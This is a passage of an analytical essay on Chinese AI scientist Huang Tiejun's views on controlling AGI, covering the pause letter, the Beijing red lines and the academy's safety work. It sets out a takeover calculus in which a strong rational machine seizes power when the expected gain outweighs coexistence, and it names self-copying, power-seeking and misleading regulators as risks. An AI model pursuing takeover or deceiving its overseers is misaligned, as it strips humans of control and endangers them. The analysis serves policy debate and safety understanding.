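Token prediction affects whether people can control AGI as well as when it will arrive. Huang told The Intellectual that before 2018, designers controlled every piece of a system's logic "almost like gods" (Geopolitechs's translation). Since then, he said, intelligence has evolved out of data through a process that nobody fully understands. On this account, developers have already given up control over how a system works inside, and Huang's warnings are about whether they can still control what it does.

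### What Huang has said

No known transcript records what Huang said about control at the 2023 or 2024 BAAI Conference, including anything he said after Hinton's closing talk, so there is no good basis for claiming that he told either meeting control was impossible. His other remarks from around those years come mainly from translations by Logogram, which does not always name the occasion.

In one warning, Huang said he found AI frightening because it can learn almost anything and works thousands of times faster than people do. The speed may matter more for control than the learning does. At 1,000 times human speed, a system would do eight hours of human thinking in 29 seconds, and the equivalent of 19 years of it in the week a committee might take to respond. But fast thinking doesn't make laboratories or factories run faster, and people can use equally fast software to watch the system.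 Speed therefore rules out supervision by unaided people, but it doesn't show that people would lose control.

Huang also separates sudden risks from gradual ones. The danger of the first atomic bomb was obvious at once, while pollution from chemical fertiliser is hard to measure but does serious damage over time. He counts the low-quality text that language models produce as a gradual risk. Loss of control could be sudden or gradual, since people might hand over decisions one by one until taking them back was impractical. People were still able to respond after the first atomic explosion in 1945, which makes the bomb a slightly comforting comparison. Hinton and Tegmark doubted that people would have that chance with a superhuman system.

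Huang has called for "investing as much in responding to risks" as in development, though he doubted that this was realistic. Taken literally, his proposal would devote half of the combined budget to dealing with risk. The scientists at the first International Dialogue on AI Safety in 2023 asked for less, calling on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, according to *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024).

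Huang made his most direct statements on control in June 2026. He told the BAAI Conference that "control" was probably not a realistic word for AI. The next day, he told 智东西 and other outlets that self-evolving AI, meaning AI that improves itself, is 可行但不可控, "feasible but not controllable". He added that people shouldn't exaggerate the danger.

Huang thinks control of AI in general is unlikely, and he is more definite about AI that improves itself. He does not argue in either remark that control is impossible. The word 不可控 can mean that nobody can control something yet, or that nobody ever could. Liu and colleagues used it in the 2021 paper for the risk from autonomous consciousness, then discussed countermeasures for several pages.

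### Living with what people can't control

Huang hopes for "rational coexistence" in place of control. His reason, as 智东西 summarises it, is that AI needs electricity and people need food. If the two need different things, they have less to fight over.

It helps to write down what a purely rational machine would do. Suppose it gets *c* from living alongside people. If it tries to take over, it succeeds with probability *p*, gains *v* if it succeeds, and pays a cost *k* either way. It leaves people alone when

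*c* ≥ *p* · *v* − *k*

If *c* is 10 and *v* is 30, a weak machine that has a 20 per cent chance of winning (*p*) and would lose 5 in the attempt (*k*) expects to gain only 1 from a takeover. That is less than 10, so it coexists. A strong machine with a 95 per cent chance of winning and a loss of 1 expects to gain 27.5, so it attempts a takeover. As machines get stronger, *p* approaches 1 and *k* approaches 0, and peace depends on whether *c* is at least as large as *v*, which rationality can't guarantee. The machine must either care about people or want little of what they have.

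Huang's point about food and electricity amounts to a claim that *v* is small. That may be too optimistic, because power stations and farms both need land and water. People have driven many species to extinction without competing with them for food.

His other image of the relationship partly supplies the missing care. A backdrop at the 2026 conference read "100 kinds of relationship between humans and AI", and Huang's answer was parents and children, according to 经济观察报's *智源黄铁军：人类与AI就是父母与孩子的关系* (2026). Parents lose control of their children and usually consider this a success. But a child shares its parents' biology and grows up slowly among other people, so parents can count on much that AI developers can't. A model trained on human writing inherits some human habits of thought, but nobody knows whether these include the ones that lead grown children to look after their parents.

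Huang has also called AGI the "guardian" and "expander" of human civilisation. As Logogram describes his vision, AGI would help people deal with climate change and "transcend the limitations of the human body", and it would spread into space while people "watch over" the Earth. As in the 2015 essay, Huang expects people to lose control but still thinks things can go well. Readers who take "not controllable" to mean "catastrophic" will think him more pessimistic than he is.

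### The pause letter and the Beijing red lines

Huang has signed two public appeals that go further than his interviews. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) objected that developers were racing to build minds that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control". It called for a public and verifiable six-month halt, which governments should impose if the laboratories would not agree. During the halt, developers and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols strict enough to make new systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". More than 31,000 people signed the appeal.

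*Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"*, a survey published in April 2023, notes that some Chinese professionals besides Huang had also signed the letter. Signing had little practical effect on the academy, because its own models were well below GPT-4 and the pause would not have applied to them. Still, it was unusual for the head of a state-backed laboratory to sign, and if the academy had caught up, Huang would have been on record as wanting it to stop.

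He later overestimated the letter's effect. In mid-2025, he said it was the reason OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5. Logogram calls this implausible, since OpenAI had released several major models in the meantime, including the reasoning model o1, and seems to have held back the name "GPT-5" for fear that a small improvement would disappoint. The letter did not achieve the halt its signatories had asked for, which covered any system more powerful than GPT-4, including o1.

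The second appeal came out of the Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in March 2024. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Huang as a signatory of the Beijing statement only, and not of the ones from Oxford or Venice. The Beijing signatories warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" and compared the task with the scientific cooperation that helped to avert nuclear war. They proposed that no AI system should be able to:

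- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power;
- help people to build weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of these lines.

The first red line covers self-evolving AI, which Huang called uncontrollable two years later. If self-improvement is feasible and nobody can control it, that is a very strong reason to ban it. But in the 2026 interview he went on to talk about coexistence.

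### Spears, shields and understanding

In the mid-2025 interview in which he praised the pause letter, Huang also argued against slowing down. The interviewer asked whether it was contradictory to push for both capability and safety. Huang replied that nobody should blunt a spear for fear that it is too sharp, and that people should build stronger shields instead. The Chinese word for contradiction, 矛盾, is literally "spear-shield", so his reply was partly a joke. Logogram compares his position to "def/acc", short for defensive acceleration, the view that people should deal with dangerous technology mainly by speeding up the development of defenses against it.

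In 2026 The Intellectual asked Huang whether building large models could be rigorous science if nobody ever understood the principles behind them. He said that understanding was "not necessary", explaining that he meant it shouldn't be a prerequisite, not that it was useless. People who waited for a complete theory, he said, might not build AI even in 300 years. He said the priority now is engineering and scaling. He admitted that he used to think otherwise.

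These views fit together best if they start from Huang's 2018 claim that nobody can halt the evolution of intelligence. If so, a permanent stop is impossible, but a short pause can still give people time to make shields, which is roughly what the letter's signatories wanted from a six-month pause. Red lines are also compatible with the claim, because they forbid only a few specific abilities. Understanding comes after building because researchers can't study a system that doesn't exist yet. And since control will probably fail in the end, people should also prepare to live with machines they don't control.

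The position is coherent, and Huang's remark about understanding sounds less reckless in context. He was answering a question about whether AI engineering counts as science, not whether it is safe to release a system that its makers don't understand.

But his safety commitments depend on the understanding he is willing to postpone. To enforce the last red line, a regulator has to find out whether a system is misleading its makers. One way is to understand its internal workings. Another is to test its behaviour, but Huang told the same interviewer that any finite test gives only a small window onto intelligence. If people can't understand the system or rely on the tests, they can't know whether it has crossed the line. The 2021 paper listed models that nobody can interpret as its first source of risk, largely for this reason.

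Huang's favourite precedent, the aeroplane, doesn't remove the difficulty. A crash in the Wright brothers' day endangered only the people on board, but regulators now demand a great deal of evidence before an airliner carries passengers. The pause letter's signatories wanted something closer to the second standard, writing that people should develop powerful AI only once they are confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable. This sets a prerequisite for development, though it doesn't require a complete theory.

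Defenses, or shields, work well against people who misuse AI. Better software security, for example, protects against both human hackers and AI systems. But a machine that chooses its own targets can also look for gaps in the shield, and if it designs its successors, their ability to attack, the spear, may improve faster than the shield does. Huang concedes most of this in his own phrase for self-evolving AI.

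Huang probably changed his emphasis. In 2023 and 2024 he backed limits on the most dangerous AI development, and in 2025 and 2026 he talked more about defence, scaling and coexistence. Logogram found no sign in the 2025 interview that he regretted supporting a pause. His current view would be clearer if someone asked him whether he would sign the letter again, with the academy's own models included.

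### Safety research at the academy

Logogram's sharpest criticism is that the academy "has not been a major producer of AI safety and security research", so Huang's call for equal investment doesn't match how his own institution spends its money. By contrast, Logogram credits Shanghai AI Laboratory, the academy's nearest counterpart, with much of China's best work on testing AI for dangerous capabilities. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, although Logogram doubts that some of the research he promotes as safety work differs much from ordinary training.

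The academy has taken some steps on safety. In 2019, Huang's first year in charge, it issued the Beijing AI Principles with several universities and companies. The principles encouraged research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence. The academy also built the FlagEval testing platform, hosted the safety forum in 2023 and was the partner for the 2024 dialogue. Barchart's *Unprecedented Global Momentum* (2026), an announcement of that year's conference, still lists AI safety among the themes.

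Most of this work is holding meetings and drafting documents. FlagEval is closer to research, but China Policy describes it simply as a model evaluation system, and a general test of what models can do doesn't show whether people can control them. The academy's best-known technical products are models, from WuDao to Emu3. So the criticism seems right about research. It undervalues the meetings, though, because one that gets Hinton and senior Chinese scientists to agree on red lines may be worth more than a few extra papers.

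Huang also isn't the only person responsible, since a chairman has less say over research than a director. But he was the academy's director for its first five years.

The academy's practice of giving models away could both help and hinder control. Chinese developers defend open models partly because security teams can inspect, modify and deploy them for defence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In Huang's terms, open models are material for shields. But nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The statement from the 2023 dialogue, which Zhang Hongjiang signed but Huang did not, recommended that governments be able to shut down a system that crosses a red line, "including all copies". Being unable to recall copies hardly mattered for the academy's 2023 models, which were too weak to be dangerous,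 but it would matter for a strong model.

Safety research in China is also uneven outside the academy. Concordia AI, which surveys Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI, finds strong work on robustness and growing attention to risks such as power-seeking, but less work on interpreting the most advanced models. Interpretability research would have to catch up if engineers build these systems before understanding them.

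### Who was listening

Few people have responded to Huang specifically. The main English-language analysis of his warnings is Logogram's essay, which describes his views and those of two other scientists as broadly reasonable but fuzzy in places, as if nobody had challenged them hard enough. It also suggests that some Chinese experts talk about safety to join a global class of farsighted technical people, and that this is more likely when their interest is recent and shallow. Huang's interest goes back to 2015, so this suspicion applies less to him than to most.

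Coverage of the 2023 conference gave more room to the visitors. Knight (2023), reporting for WIRED, quoted Altman's appeal for Chinese help with alignment.

Much more has been written about Chinese scientists as a group, usually to settle an argument about American policy. Thompson (2026) sets out the argument in *How China Thinks About AI*: America must slow down before a machine escapes human control, it can't do so unless China does too, and China won't. Evidence that Chinese scientists are worried bears on the claim that China won't slow down.

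Wasil and Durgin collected such evidence by searching in Chinese for terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment", and by looking for statements by officials and senior academics. Their first example, which they attribute to a paper by computer scientists at Peking University, is a warning that an intelligence explosion would by default be catastrophic. This is very likely the 2021 paper, so they may be citing Huang without naming him. They also quote Fang Binxing, a network security specialist, on machines that might harm people to defend their own "right to survive".

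They concluded that experts in both countries share an understanding of some of the dangers. But they looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, and said that their search was neither systematic nor comprehensive. A collection made this way can show that some influential people are worried, but not how many, because it leaves out everyone who disagrees or has never mentioned the subject. The same caution applies to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), in which an American institute that works on AI risk gathers similar statements. One is from Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction.

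By 2025, Huang had been writing about the risks for ten years. That year Thomas Mahnken, who heads an American defence think tank, told a congressional hearing that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" about them in China. Even a modest collection of such writing is enough to answer the strongest sceptics.

Other doubters argue more cautiously that Chinese officials may be worried about different things. Thorbecke's *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (2026) describes an essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, whose chief fear was that deepfakes and influence operations would damage social stability. Chen ranked cyber threats second and didn't mention extinction. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, thought safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but remained tied to geopolitical competition. After Xi Jinping spoke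 at the 2026 World AI Conference, a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* could not tell whether talk of restricting access to Chinese open models came from worry about alignment or about leaking know-how.

The official position has moved since Huang signed the pause letter. In February 2025 China launched a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats as important evidence about the country's safety debate. In November 2026 an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article didn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's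 own view.

Chinese companies are pursuing technology that Huang says nobody can control. Zhipu, for instance, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies now believe in AGI but don't yet take superintelligence seriously. Huang has taken superintelligence seriously since 2015 and still wants scaling to continue.
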